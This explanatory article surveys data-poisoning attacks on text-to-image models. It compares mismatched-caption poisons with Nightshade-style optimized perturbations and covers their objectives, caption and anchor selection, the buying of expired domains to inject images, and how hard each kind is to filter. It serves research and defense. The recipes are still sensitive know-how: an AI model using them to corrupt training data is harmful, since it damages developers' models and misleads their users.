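# Mismatched-Caption Poisons and Optimized Feature-Space Poisons for Text-to-Image Models

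## How a text-to-image model learns from captions, and two ways to mislead it

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, draws a picture from a written description. Developers train these models on millions or even billions of captioned images, many of them gathered from the web, and there are far too many to check by hand. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by slipping bad image-caption pairs into the collection, so that the finished model draws the wrong thing for a particular word. For example, a user types "a photo of a dog" and gets a cat.

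The simplest bad pair is an ordinary photo of a cat with a caption about a dog. A more laborious kind starts with a real photo of a dog and a true caption. The poisoner changes the pixels so slightly that people still see a dog, but the part of the model that converts images into numbers produces numbers close to those of a cat. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) made this method well known. It takes computation and access to a suitable model, whereas anyone can write a false caption.

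### How training works

Most of the research concerns latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Developers first train an autoencoder, which has two networks: an image encoder that compresses a picture into a small block of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. In Stable Diffusion v1-1, an early release, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps 4 numbers per position, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. This reduces a 512 by 512 color image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The compressed numbers are the image's features, and the rest of training works on them alone.

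The part that learns to draw is a denoising network. For each training pair, the encoder turns the picture into features z. The training program adds random noise ε to them, in an amount that depends on a randomly chosen step t, which gives a noisy version zₜ. Meanwhile a text encoder turns the caption y into a list of vectors τ(y). The denoising network receives zₜ, t and τ(y) and predicts the noise. Training then adjusts its weights to reduce the average squared error:

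loss = average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. To draw a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise in many small steps with the user's prompt in place of the caption, and hands the result to the decoder.

When the noise is heavy, the noisy features could have come from almost any picture, so the caption is the best clue to the original features. Over many pairs with "dog" in the caption, the network learns what sort of features go with the word. The loss does not measure whether a caption is true, so if the pictures captioned "dog" have cat features, the network minimizes the loss by predicting cat features for "dog".

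The denoising network takes in the caption through cross-attention. At several layers, it computes a query vector for each position in the image features, and a key vector and a value vector for each piece of the caption. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Each position receives a mixture of the values, weighted toward the words whose keys best match its query. For example, a position where a dog's ear is forming can draw mostly on "dog" and hardly at all on "grass".

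Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, studied how poisoning affects this link. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 pairs, including 200 poisons meant to turn "bird" into "chandelier". Then they prompted the model for "a photo of bird" and plotted which regions of the picture attended to the word "bird". The plot showed a chandelier. It showed the outline of a bird for a model updated on clean data and for one in which they had poisoned "fish" toward "bicycle". The plots show that the wrong association is visible in cross-attention and that poisoning one word can leave another intact. They don't prove that the association sits only in cross-attention, because they cover just a few examples and training also changes other layers of the denoising network.

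The image encoder and the text encoder normally stay fixed during this training. Rombach and colleagues originally trained their text encoder together with the denoising network, but Stable Diffusion v1 uses a ready-made one and leaves it unchanged. Ding and colleagues note that all Stable Diffusion 1.x models share one autoencoder, and that the 2.x models kept its encoder and adjusted only the decoder. SDXL, a larger successor, has a retrained autoencoder. A fixed encoder is very convenient for the altered-photo method because a poisoner can optimize an image against a public encoder today, and the image will produce the same features if a developer trains with that encoder a year later.

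Developers can train the denoising network from scratch, with random starting weights, or continue training a network that already works, which papers usually call "fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is a normal step in producing public models. Version 1-2 of Stable Diffusion, for example, is version 1-1 trained for another 515,000 steps on a filtered subset of the data. When a model is trained from scratch, a poison competes with clean dog pictures from the beginning, while in fine-tuning it has to displace an association that the network already has.

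Experiments on training from scratch are small by industrial standards. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used about 500,000 image-caption pairs and ten days on a single A100 processor. According to the CompVis model card, Stable Diffusion v1 took 150,000 A100 hours, roughly 600 times as much processor time.

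### Two poisons for the word "dog"

The word that the poisoner wants to spoil is the attacked concept, C. What the model draws instead is the destination concept, A. With "dog" as C and "cat" as A, the pairs look like this:

| Training pair | What a person sees | Caption | Features from the image encoder | What the model learns to draw for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A dog | "a photo of a dog" | Those of a dog picture | A dog |
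| Mismatched-caption poison | A cat | "a photo of a dog" | Those of a cat picture | A cat |
| Optimized feature-space poison | A dog | "a photo of a dog" | Close to those of a chosen cat picture | A cat |

Papers often call the mismatched-caption poison "dirty-label" and the optimized feature-space poison "clean-label", where the label is the caption. The pixel change in an optimized poison is called the perturbation, and the limit on its size is called the budget. The chosen cat picture is called the anchor image.

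Since the denoising network works on features, not the original pixels, the two poisons have nearly the same effect on it. They differ mainly in what a person or another program would notice when looking at the image and caption together. Their effects aren't identical because the mismatched-caption poison is a real cat picture, while the optimized poison's features only get as close to a cat picture's as the budget allows.

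Rombach and colleagues designed the image encoder to discard fine detail that people barely perceive, and left the content of the scene to the denoising network. The encoder doesn't classify animals, so "cat features" is shorthand for a block of numbers close to the block for a particular picture of a cat. The poisoner therefore doesn't have to fool a system that can recognize cats.

The papers use the word "target" in opposite senses. Wu and colleagues call the attacked concept the "target" and the destination the "reference" concept. Ding and colleagues use "target" for the destination. Shan and colleagues call the attacked concept "targeted" and the other the "destination" concept. The terms "attacked" and "destination" avoid this confusion.

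### Why a few hundred images can matter

Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed bad samples to make up nearly 20% of the training set, which seems impractical against a model trained on billions of images. Shan and colleagues pointed out that what matters is how many images teach the targeted word, rather than the size of the whole set. Even "dog" accounts for only about 0.1% of the set they examined. In a collection of 500,000 pairs, that is 500 images, so a few hundred poisons would be a large share of what the model learns about dogs. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same point about LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used public collection in which many concepts have so few images that even tens of poisons can bias the result. In a collection of two billion pairs, however, 0.1% is two million images, and a few hundred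 poisons would be a tiny minority unless they arrived later, in a smaller batch for continued training.

An attacker can get images into such a collection by buying lapsed internet domains. Web-scale datasets are often lists of image addresses with captions, and some of those addresses belong to domains whose registration has expired. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack on LAION-400M, a list of 400 million pairs, using domains available for $1,000 in total. Poisoning 1,000 images was enough to make a newly trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. That model was an image classifier, so the success rate doesn't carry over to image generators, but the same method can get images into their training data. The attackers had no control over the captions, but a mismatched-caption poison doesn't require it. Whoever buys a domain that once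 hosted a dog photo can put a cat photo at the same address, where it will be paired with the old dog caption.

### How researchers score an attack

Image-text match is usually measured with CLIP, a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. Its image encoder and text encoder output vectors in the same space. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) of the N true pairings and lowers it for the N² − N false ones.

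The trained model can classify pictures without further training. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the user puts each candidate label into a template such as "A photo of a {object}", computes a text vector for each, and picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's.

Stable Diffusion v1 uses CLIP's text encoder to process captions. Dataset builders also use CLIP scores to remove pairs whose image and caption match poorly, a check known as an alignment filter. CLIP's image encoder learned to match images with text, while the generator's image encoder is a separate network that learned to compress images so that a decoder can rebuild them. A perturbation that moves a dog photo toward a cat in the generator's features therefore may not do so in CLIP's.

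The attack success rate is the share of images generated for C that a classifier or human raters label as not showing C. Shan and colleagues used both CLIP and human raters. Wu and colleagues had CLIP choose among the 100 most common concepts in the dataset. They generated 10 images for each of 25 attacked concepts, so each of their percentages is typically based on 250 images. Even clean models have a rate above zero, because they sometimes draw badly and CLIP sometimes errs. Clean models scored below 8% in the Nightshade tests, and Wu and colleagues' clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored about 9%.

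Another limitation of the measure is that it counts any failure to draw a dog as a success, whether the model draws a perfect cat or a gray smear. A high score therefore shows that the poison damaged the model's ability to draw dogs, but not whether it made the model draw cats instead.

### What the optimization might buy

People usually see stealth as the benefit of optimized poisons. A person sees at once that a cat captioned "dog" is wrong, and an alignment filter has a good chance of catching it, but an optimized pair looks fine. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of a related attack, gives stealth as the reason for clean-label methods. However, stealth depends on the check being used. A picture that matches its caption perfectly may still carry a perturbation that a perturbation detector could find.

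Optimization might also reduce the number of samples needed to reach a given attack success rate. This doesn't follow from stealth, since a poison could easily be harder to spot but weaker per image. The budget puts the optimized poison at a disadvantage, because the poison can only approximate cat features, but the poisoner can choose anchor images that all push in the same direction. An attacker could also choose equally good cat pictures and caption them "dog", so a comparison between optimized poisons and random cat photos doesn't separate the effect of the hidden alteration from the effect of better cat pictures.

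The two kinds of poison also differ in transfer, meaning how well a poison made with one model works on another. The poisoner has to optimize against some model, the surrogate, and the developer may train a different one. A mismatched-caption poison needs no surrogate, because any competent encoder represents a cat photo as a cat. Optimization is therefore more likely to reduce transfer than improve it, and Wu and colleagues expect clean-label poisons made for one model to have little effect on others.

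An experiment can settle one of these matters and leave the other two open. Counting how many poisons it takes to spoil "dog" in an unfiltered training run measures their strength, but doesn't show how many would have survived a filter. Even the strongest mismatched-caption poison is useless if the developer replaces web captions with ones written by a vision-language model (recaptioning), because the cat photo then gets a caption about a cat. An optimized poison that passes every check achieves little if the developer's encoder encodes it as a dog.

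## How each kind of poison is made

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues began with mismatched captions as a simple attack, then designed Nightshade to work with fewer poison samples and be harder to spot. Nightshade differs from the simple attack in several ways, most of them unrelated to hiding the poison.

### The mismatched-caption recipe

To attack a concept C, such as "dog", the poisoner goes through four steps:

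1. Choose a destination concept A, such as "cat".
2. Collect captions that contain the word for C and don't mention A.
3. Collect images that clearly show A and contain no trace of C.
4. Pair each caption with one of the images.

The exclusions keep correct associations out of the poisoned pairs. A cat photo would partly match the caption "a dog chasing a cat", and a photo of a cat next to a dog would partly teach the model what a dog looks like.

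Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls both the picture and the caption for a small number of samples, but can't change the rest of the data or the training. On the web, the caption is often the alt text, the description attached to an image in the page's code. Shawn Shan, Nightshade's lead author, told the journalist Jon Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that the simple attack is to post a picture of a cat and change its alt text to "a picture of a dog". He added that such pairs are fairly easy to remove.

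The false caption may not survive recaptioning either, which Wu and colleagues describe as a normal part of building today's training sets.

### Nightshade's three steps

A Nightshade poisoner starts with real, correctly captioned images of C and an open text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion. The recipe uses the model's text encoder, generator and image encoder.

To choose captions, the poisoner uses the text encoder to turn the word "dog" and every caption in the collection into vectors. The poisoner keeps the 5,000 captions with the highest cosine similarity to the word and draws the required number from them at random. "A photo of a dog" would presumably rank much higher than "our picnic at the lake with the kids and the dog". The random draw makes it harder for a defender to reproduce the selection.

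**Generating anchors.** For each poison, the poisoner prompts the generator with "a photo of A", or "a painting in style of A" if A is an artistic style. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025) shows cat anchors made by prompting a clean SDXL model with "a photo of cat" several times.

**Perturbing the real images.** The poisoner matches each chosen caption's original photo with a different anchor, using each anchor only once. A program then adjusts the photo's pixels until the image encoder gives it features close to the anchor's. The poisoner puts the altered photo back with its original caption and leaves the anchor out of the training set.

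Every caption stays with its own photo, so the two match in detail. If the caption mentions a brown dog on a beach, the photo shows one.

### The objective

For a dog photo x and an anchor xₐ, the program looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

‖F(x + δ) − F(xₐ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

- F is the image encoder, so F(xₐ) is the anchor's block of features.
- δ is the change to the photo, one number for each color value of each pixel.
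- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. The program subtracts one block of features from the other, squares every difference and adds them up.
- LPIPS is an estimate of how different two images look to a person.
- p is the budget, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.07.
- α controls how much going over the budget counts against the result.

The first term pulls the dog photo toward the cat picture in feature space. The second term is zero until the visible change exceeds the budget. For example, an LPIPS distance of 0.05 adds no penalty, while 0.09 adds 0.02α. Keeping the change well below the budget therefore doesn't reduce the penalty further. Because this is a penalty rather than a hard limit, the change may go slightly over the budget if that brings the features much closer.

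The search takes 500 steps of Adam, a standard optimization algorithm. At each step the program runs the altered photo through the encoder, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower it. This calculation requires the encoder's weights, so the attacker needs an open model.

Stable Diffusion's features keep the spatial layout of the picture, and the squared distance compares them position by position, so the numbers for the upper left of the dog photo have to approach those for the upper left of the anchor. The target is one cat in one pose, and a dog photo with a very different composition presumably starts farther from it.

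Shan and colleagues took 94 seconds to make each poison image on a Titan RTX graphics card, so a hundred would take about 2.6 hours.

The same laboratory released Nightshade as a free application for artists. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* describes settings for intensity and render quality. Higher intensity makes the poison stronger but changes the image more visibly, and render quality sets how long the program searches. On a computer without a suitable graphics card, a job that should take 20 minutes can take 5 hours if other programs are using the memory.

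The application also simplifies the choice of captions. It suggests a one-word tag for the main subject, the artist corrects it if necessary, and the guide recommends putting that word in the alt text, in a caption or near the image. The experiments in the paper picked from the 5,000 best captions in a large collection, which an artist protecting a drawing can't do. They therefore tested a more controlled attack than the one artists carry out, and their results may not apply to it.

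### What a budget of 0.07 means

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a distance despite its name, so identical images score zero. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a better measure than pixel-by-pixel difference. Blurring a photo, for instance, changes its look a lot but its pixel values only a little.

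Their method passes both images through a network that has already learned a visual task, usually classification, and compares the network's internal activations at several layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕᵥ − ŷ₀ₗₕᵥ)‖²

Here ŷₗₕᵥ is the list of activations for image x at layer l and position (h, v), scaled to length one, and ŷ₀ₗₕᵥ is the same for x₀. The weights wₗ multiply each channel separately (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication). The formula averages the squared differences over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions in each layer, then adds up these averages.

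Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgments. They showed people a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. Across six test sets, one person's choice matched another's 73.9% of the time. Distances computed from three classification networks matched people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time even before the fitting, compared with 63.2% for plain pixel distance. Guessing would give 50%, so LPIPS improves on pixel distance but is still a fairly noisy measure of how similar two images look to people.

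The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels, and the distortions included noise, blur, compression and artifacts from image-processing networks. The study's participants didn't judge perturbations optimized against an encoder. An optimizer working within a fixed LPIPS limit may find changes that are more noticeable than their LPIPS score suggests. A score below 0.07 is decent evidence that a poison still looks like a dog, but it doesn't show that people wouldn't notice the alteration.

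### Earlier attacks on image classifiers

The idea of hiding one image's features in another came from work on classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to mislabel one particular test image t. They took a base image b from the class they wanted it to land in, and computed a poison

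p = the image x that minimizes ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer and β sets how closely the poison must resemble the base image. Suppose t is a photo of a fish and b a photo of a dog. The poison looks like a dog and has the correct label "dog", but its features are those of the fish. A classifier that learns to call the poison a dog will tend to call the fish a dog too. Researchers call this a feature collision.

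Nightshade's objective has the same two parts, but the second differs in that Shafahi and colleagues penalized every pixel difference from the base image, while Nightshade allows any change within a perceptual budget. Nightshade also has a broader goal, which is to change what the model associates with a word, and the poisoner can create anchors freely rather than match one given picture. Shafahi and colleagues also mention a counterpart to the mismatched-caption poison, in which an attacker who controls the labels could simply add the fish photo with the label "dog".

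Their results depended heavily on which parts of the network the victim retrained. When they retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, a standard classifier, to tell dogs from fish, a single poison succeeded in all 1,099 trials. They warn against expecting this in general, because that layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit almost anything. When they retrained all the layers of a smaller network, one poison didn't work, because the network adjusted its early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class. It took about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

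Latent diffusion models are closer to the easier case because their image encoder is fixed, so training can't move the altered dog photo's features back toward those of ordinary dogs.

A feature collision also tends to fail if the victim uses an encoder that the attacker didn't have. *Convex Polytope*, the attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), addresses this by computing several poisons together on several substitute networks. The poisons' features surround the target's, and any linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label must give that label to everything between them, including the target.

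But the target often ended up near the edge of the surrounded region, where a small difference between networks could leave it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed this by requiring the average of the poisons' features to match the target, which puts the target near the center. When the victim retrained the whole network, this raised the success rate by 26.75% on average over Convex Polytope, and it ran 12 times as fast. Nightshade's objective uses one encoder and matches each poison to its own anchor, so it includes neither refinement.

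### How Glaze differs

People often confuse Nightshade with *Glaze* (2023), an earlier tool from the same laboratory that also adds small perturbations to artwork. Glaze is meant to stop people from imitating an artist's style by fine-tuning a text-to-image model on that artist's pictures. It alters the pictures so that the fine-tuned model learns the wrong style. The fine-tuning set may contain just a few images, and most or all of them may be perturbed. Nightshade targets general models, so its poisons have to work even when the training set also contains many clean images of the same concept.

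The two objectives are almost identical, including the LPIPS penalty, but their anchors are different. Glaze runs the artwork through a style-transfer program, which repaints the same scene in another style, such as Van Gogh's, and uses the repainted copy as the anchor. For a portrait of a woman by a window, the anchor is a portrait of the same woman by the same window, so the perturbation only needs to change the style.

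Glaze leaves an image's content alone to conserve its perturbation budget. A face-recognition network keeps mainly the information that identifies a person, while a text-to-image model's encoder has to keep enough to rebuild the picture, including objects, positions and colors. *Glaze* reports that the same shift in features therefore takes a larger perturbation in these encoders, and that two older tools made for face recognition worked poorly on art even with highly visible changes. Nightshade has to change the content to turn a dog into a cat, so one would expect its poisons to fall well short of their anchors.

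Glaze can also succeed with only a partial shift in style, because an awkward blend of two styles is already useless to the imitator. A partial shift from dog to cat, by contrast, may still produce something that a classifier recognizes as a dog. In the paper's main survey, over 92% of the 1,156 artists found Glaze's changes small enough not to spoil the value of their work, although Shan's dissertation reports that artists became less willing to post altered pictures as the budget rose.

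### Which choices add strength and which hide the poison

With both recipes side by side, it's possible to sort Nightshade's choices by what they are for:

| Choice | Mismatched-caption recipe | Nightshade | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | Any that name C and not A | Those closest to C in the text encoder | Strength |
| Destination | One A for all poisons | One A for all poisons | Strength |
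| Picture that supplies the features of A | Any clear picture of A | A generated "photo of A" | Strength |
| Picture that enters the training set | The picture of A itself | A real picture of C with a perturbation | Concealment |

Focused captions make a poison stronger because training on "a photo of a dog" affects almost only what the model learns about "dog", while a caption about a picnic spreads the effect across "picnic", "lake" and "kids".

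Giving all the poisons for a concept the same destination keeps them from working against each other. If half of them pulled "dog" toward cats and half toward bicycles, each half would undo some of the other's effect. The mismatched-caption recipe already uses a single destination. Consistency matters even more for the released application, because its users don't coordinate. The University of Chicago says this is why the software needs to know the subject of each picture, so that all images of cars, for instance, look like cows to the model.

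Generated anchors serve the same purpose. Images from the web can show cats half hidden under sofas, drawn as cartoons or tiny in a garden. A generator prompted with "a photo of cat" usually produces a typical cat in plain view, so generated anchors resemble each other more, and the poisons made from them teach the model roughly the same thing.

Only the last row of the table involves the perturbation. A poisoner could pair the focused captions from Nightshade's first step directly with the anchors from its second and skip the third. This would produce a mismatched-caption poison that keeps all the choices that make Nightshade strong but lacks its concealment. The optimized poison imitates this same pair in feature space, with some error because the pixel budget limits the perturbation.

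If Nightshade needs fewer samples than randomly collected cat photos do, the reason may therefore be its captions and anchors, which take almost no effort to copy. Ding and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They made the images for their mismatched pairs by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "a photo of" the destination concept, and they made their optimized poisons with Nightshade's released code. Both kinds of poison used captions from LAION-Aesthetics.

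Optimized poisons, unlike mismatched-caption ones, could be made stronger by choosing a destination and images to perturb that start out close together. Some dog photos must lie closer to a given cat picture than others, and some destinations closer to "dog" than others, so a careful choice could bring the features nearer to the anchor within the same budget. Ding and colleagues suggest this but left it for future work.

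## Why the two should differ in strength: the theoretical accounts

If Nightshade's strength comes from its captions and anchors, an optimized poison should be no stronger than its anchor image paired with the same caption. The training loss gives a simple reason to expect this.

### The image enters the loss only through the encoder

With the image encoder F written out, the loss for an image x with a caption y is

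average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε̂(aₜF(x) + bₜε, t, τ(y))‖²

The numbers aₜ and bₜ set the amounts of features and noise in the mixture at step t. The pixels of x affect the loss only through F(x). Training updates the denoising network using the gradient of this loss, so two images with identical features and captions change the network in the same way.

Suppose a poisoner alters a dog photo until F(x + δ) equals F(xₐ), the features of the anchor cat image. With the caption "a photo of a dog", the altered photo has the same loss as the anchor would have with that caption, at every noise level and point in training. Swapping one for the other would therefore leave the finished model unchanged. The perturbation hides the mismatch between image and caption but can't strengthen the poison. Shan and colleagues likewise say this step avoids detection "while providing the same poison effect".

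An early experiment in the Nightshade paper also suggests that perturbations alone don't make a strong poison. Concept poisons made with Glaze needed 800 samples for a successful attack, about as many as the simple mismatched pairs. This isn't a clean test of the perturbation, because Glaze was made to change style and gives every picture a different anchor.

### What an imperfect match costs

In practice the budget keeps the altered photo's features some distance from the anchor's. A simplified calculation shows how much this might weaken the poison. When the noise is so heavy that the noisy features reveal nothing about the picture, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the features paired with the caption. If there are 100 clean dog pairs and 100 optimized poisons, and each poison gets 80% of the way from dog features to cat features, the average for "dog" moves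 40% of the way to "cat". Real cat photos captioned "dog" already have cat features, so about 67 of them, used in place of the 100 optimized poisons, would move the average just as far.

More poisons can't fully make up for a poor match. If each poison gets only 80% of the way from dog to cat in feature space, the average can't move further than that, however many the poisoner adds. At 40%, it can't reach the midpoint. These percentages don't translate directly into the share of cats among the generated images, because the model forms each image over many steps and features halfway between a dog and a cat don't necessarily decode to an image that is half cat.

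Shan and colleagues don't report how close their poisons come to their anchors. Their results suggest the match is close enough to have an effect, since SDXL models generated recognizable destination objects after training on 100 or more poison samples.

Newer work on Stable Diffusion's encoder gives reasons to expect it both to resist perturbations and to be vulnerable to them. The encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each feature, and training uses μ + σn, where n is random noise. *VOID* (2026), which presents a method for protecting images from imitation, reports that the part of the encoder that computes μ shrinks perturbations and tends to restore the picture's original content. VOID therefore increases σ. This wouldn't work for a Nightshade poison, which needs particular features, because a larger σ only makes the features more random.

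*CAT* (2025), however, tested nine protective perturbation methods with a budget of 16/255 and found that all of them distorted features. Optimized perturbations can evidently overcome the encoder's resistance, although it is easier to move a dog image's features away from their original values than to make them match those of a particular cat image.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* found that the features of images altered by Glaze and Nightshade stay grouped by the images' original content, with "structured feature-level deformation rather than semantic dislocation". This does not show that the match fails, because the features came from a model that detects and removes perturbations. An altered image of a dog can have dog features in that model and cat features in Stable Diffusion's encoder.

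The leftover error could also do damage of its own. Unlike those of a real cat photo, the features of an imperfect poison may not correspond to any natural picture, and a model that learns them might draw worse images as well as wrong ones. The attack success rate counts any failure to draw a dog, so an imperfect poison could in principle score higher than the mismatched pair it imitates. The claim that an optimized poison can't be stronger than the mismatched pair is therefore strictly true only for an exact match. Ding and colleagues found a hint of this extra damage when they poisoned 500 words. The share of visually appealing outputs fell to 72% with optimized images and 77% with mismatched pairs.

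### When the developer changes the encoder

The equivalence also depends on the developer training with the same encoder that the poisoner optimized against. The encoder stays fixed while the denoising network trains, but a developer can replace or retrain the encoder beforehand.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this on purpose in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*. They retrained only the encoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on 100,000 images, for 5,000 steps of 20 images each. At each step, they searched for small perturbations, up to 8/255 per color value, that made the autoencoder reconstruct the images badly, then adjusted the encoder so that the perturbed images would decode to something close to the originals. An extra loss term kept the features of clean images near their old values so that existing denoising networks would still work with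 the new encoder.

Lee and colleagues report that this made models more robust against Nightshade. It should do little against mismatched captions, because an unaltered cat photo is already a clean image and its encoder features stay nearly the same.

### Why consistent samples need fewer copies

The equivalence argument only compares an optimized poison with its own anchor. Shan and colleagues offer a separate argument, based on interference, for why either should work better as a poison than a cat photo picked at random from the web.

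Each training pair pushes the network's weights in some direction. Ordinary dog photos differ in breed, pose, background and caption, so their pushes partly conflict, and the model learns "dog" more slowly than the number of photos would suggest. Removing this variety from the poison makes each sample more effective, which is why Nightshade uses focused captions, a single destination concept and generated anchor images.

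A toy example with invented numbers shows how this works. Each push has length 1 and two components. The first is movement from "dog" toward "cat", and the second is movement in an irrelevant direction, such as toward indoor or outdoor scenes. Of 100 clean dog pairs, 50 push by (−0.6, 0.8) and 50 push by (−0.6, −0.8). The second components cancel, so the total is (−60, 0). The table gives the number of poisons that would bring this total to zero.

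| Pair captioned "dog" | Push of each pair | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Varied cat photos from the web | (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8) | 100 |
| Generated anchor cats | (1, 0) | 60 |
| Dog photos altered to resemble those anchors | (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6) | 75 |

Random cat photos from the web push the model partly in irrelevant directions, which wastes much of their effect, while the anchors have no such waste. The altered dog photos fall in between because each is made from a different real photo and keeps some of what sets that photo apart. With these numbers, the optimized poison is stronger than the random cat photos but weaker than its own anchors. If the altered photos matched the anchors poorly enough, they would be weaker than the random cat photos too.

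In the example, the number of poisons needed also grows in proportion to the number of clean pairs, which matches the linear relationship Shan and colleagues found when they added clean data. But the example can't predict the size of the saving, which depends entirely on the chosen angles. It also assumes that variety never helps. A diffusion model learns a range of pictures for each word, so varied dog photos teach it to draw varied dogs, and varied cat photos would do the same for cats.

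Shan and colleagues present interference as the intuition behind their design. They show that the full method works, but they don't measure how strongly clean pairs push the model in conflicting directions, or test the captions, anchors and perturbations separately. The argument is plausible, but it implies only that optimized poisons should be stronger than carelessly chosen mismatched pairs.

### Alignment Difficulty

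Ding and colleagues wanted to explain model implosion, which happens when attackers poison so many words at once that the model draws incoherent pictures even for unpoisoned words.

One theoretical account models captions and images as two graphs. Each point in the text graph represents a caption's features, and each point in the image graph represents an image's features. Lines within each graph record how similar two points are. Learning to generate images then means matching every text point to the right image point, with the training pairs as known matches.

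Two kinds of clue help with this. A rough sense of which pictures suit which words gives a starting guess. The shape of the graphs helps too, because similar captions should lead to similar images. For example, if "dog" and "puppy" are close together, their pictures should be as well. Bad training pairs contradict both clues, and Alignment Difficulty (AD) measures by how much:

AD = (w/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − w)/N²) Σᵢ,ₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

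- N is the number of training pairs, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the image and caption of pair i.
- D is the distance between an image and its caption.
- D_img is the distance between two images, and D_txt the distance between two captions.
- w is the weight on the first sum, between 0 and 1.

The first part is the feature term, the average mismatch between images and their captions. The second is the structure term, which compares the distance between each pair of images with the distance between their captions. A cat photo captioned "dog" raises the feature term because the photo doesn't match its caption. It can also raise the structure term, because its caption is close to the captions of real dog photos but the cat photo isn't close to those photos.

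All distances run from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues set w to 0.8 because earlier work on matching graphs had found that value best. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on sets of 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisons for each attacked word and a random destination for each word. The sets had these values:

| Words poisoned | Poisons as a share of all pairs | AD with mismatched captions | AD with optimized poisons |
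|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 0.446 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 0.453 |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 0.465 |

AD rises with the number of poisoned words for both kinds of poison, and much faster for mismatched captions. The choice of the weight w doesn't change this pattern. With w at 0.5, Ding and colleagues got an AD of 0.331 for clean data, 0.424 for 500 words poisoned with mismatched captions, and 0.342 for 500 words poisoned with optimized images. They use the gap to explain why optimized poisons have to target more words to cause the same damage.

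### The trouble with measuring difficulty in CLIP

Ding and colleagues computed all the distances with CLIP so that AD would not depend on any one generator. This is a serious problem for comparing the two poisons, because Nightshade's perturbation targets the generator's encoder, and Shan and colleagues found that it has little effect on the features of alignment models such as CLIP. An altered dog photo with a dog caption therefore gets a low distance in CLIP regardless of its features in the generator, so optimized poisons score low on AD because of how AD is computed.

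In the published results, 40% of the pairs are poisons when 500 words are poisoned. Mismatched captions raise the feature term from 0.514 to 0.703, which works out to about 0.47 for each poison that replaces a clean pair. Optimized poisons raise it only to 0.547, or about 0.08 each. The same calculation for 100 and 250 words gives nearly the same two figures. The structure term falls slightly in both cases, so the whole rise in AD comes from how poorly the images fit their captions, as measured by CLIP.

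An alignment filter also measures this, and Ding and colleagues use the filter's score as the feature term in their analysis of defenses. Their explanation for why optimized poisons do less damage is therefore close to restating that these poisons are hard to filter out.

The mathematical proof shows that AD can rise with the number of poisoned words when concepts are well separated and each poisoned word has a different destination, but it doesn't predict a difference in strength between the two kinds of poison. To keep the algebra simple, it sets the distance between image and caption at 0 for every clean pair and 1 for every poisoned pair, so 500 poisoned words would raise the feature term by 0.4 with either kind. The difference appears only when the distances are calculated with CLIP.

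A fairer comparison would use features from the generator's own encoder. That encoder doesn't process text, but one could measure how far each poison is from clean images captioned with the same word. A well-matched optimized poison would be about as far from clean dog images as its anchor is. Any remaining gap between optimized and mismatched-caption poisons would show how much strength the optimized ones lose by matching their anchors imperfectly.

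### One curve doesn't fit both poisons

If AD determined the damage, a training set with a higher AD should produce a worse model, whichever kind of poison it contained. Ding and colleagues measure the damage by model utility, the share of generated images that meet both a minimum CLIP score for matching the prompt and a minimum aesthetics score for looking good. The clean model had a utility of 0.884.

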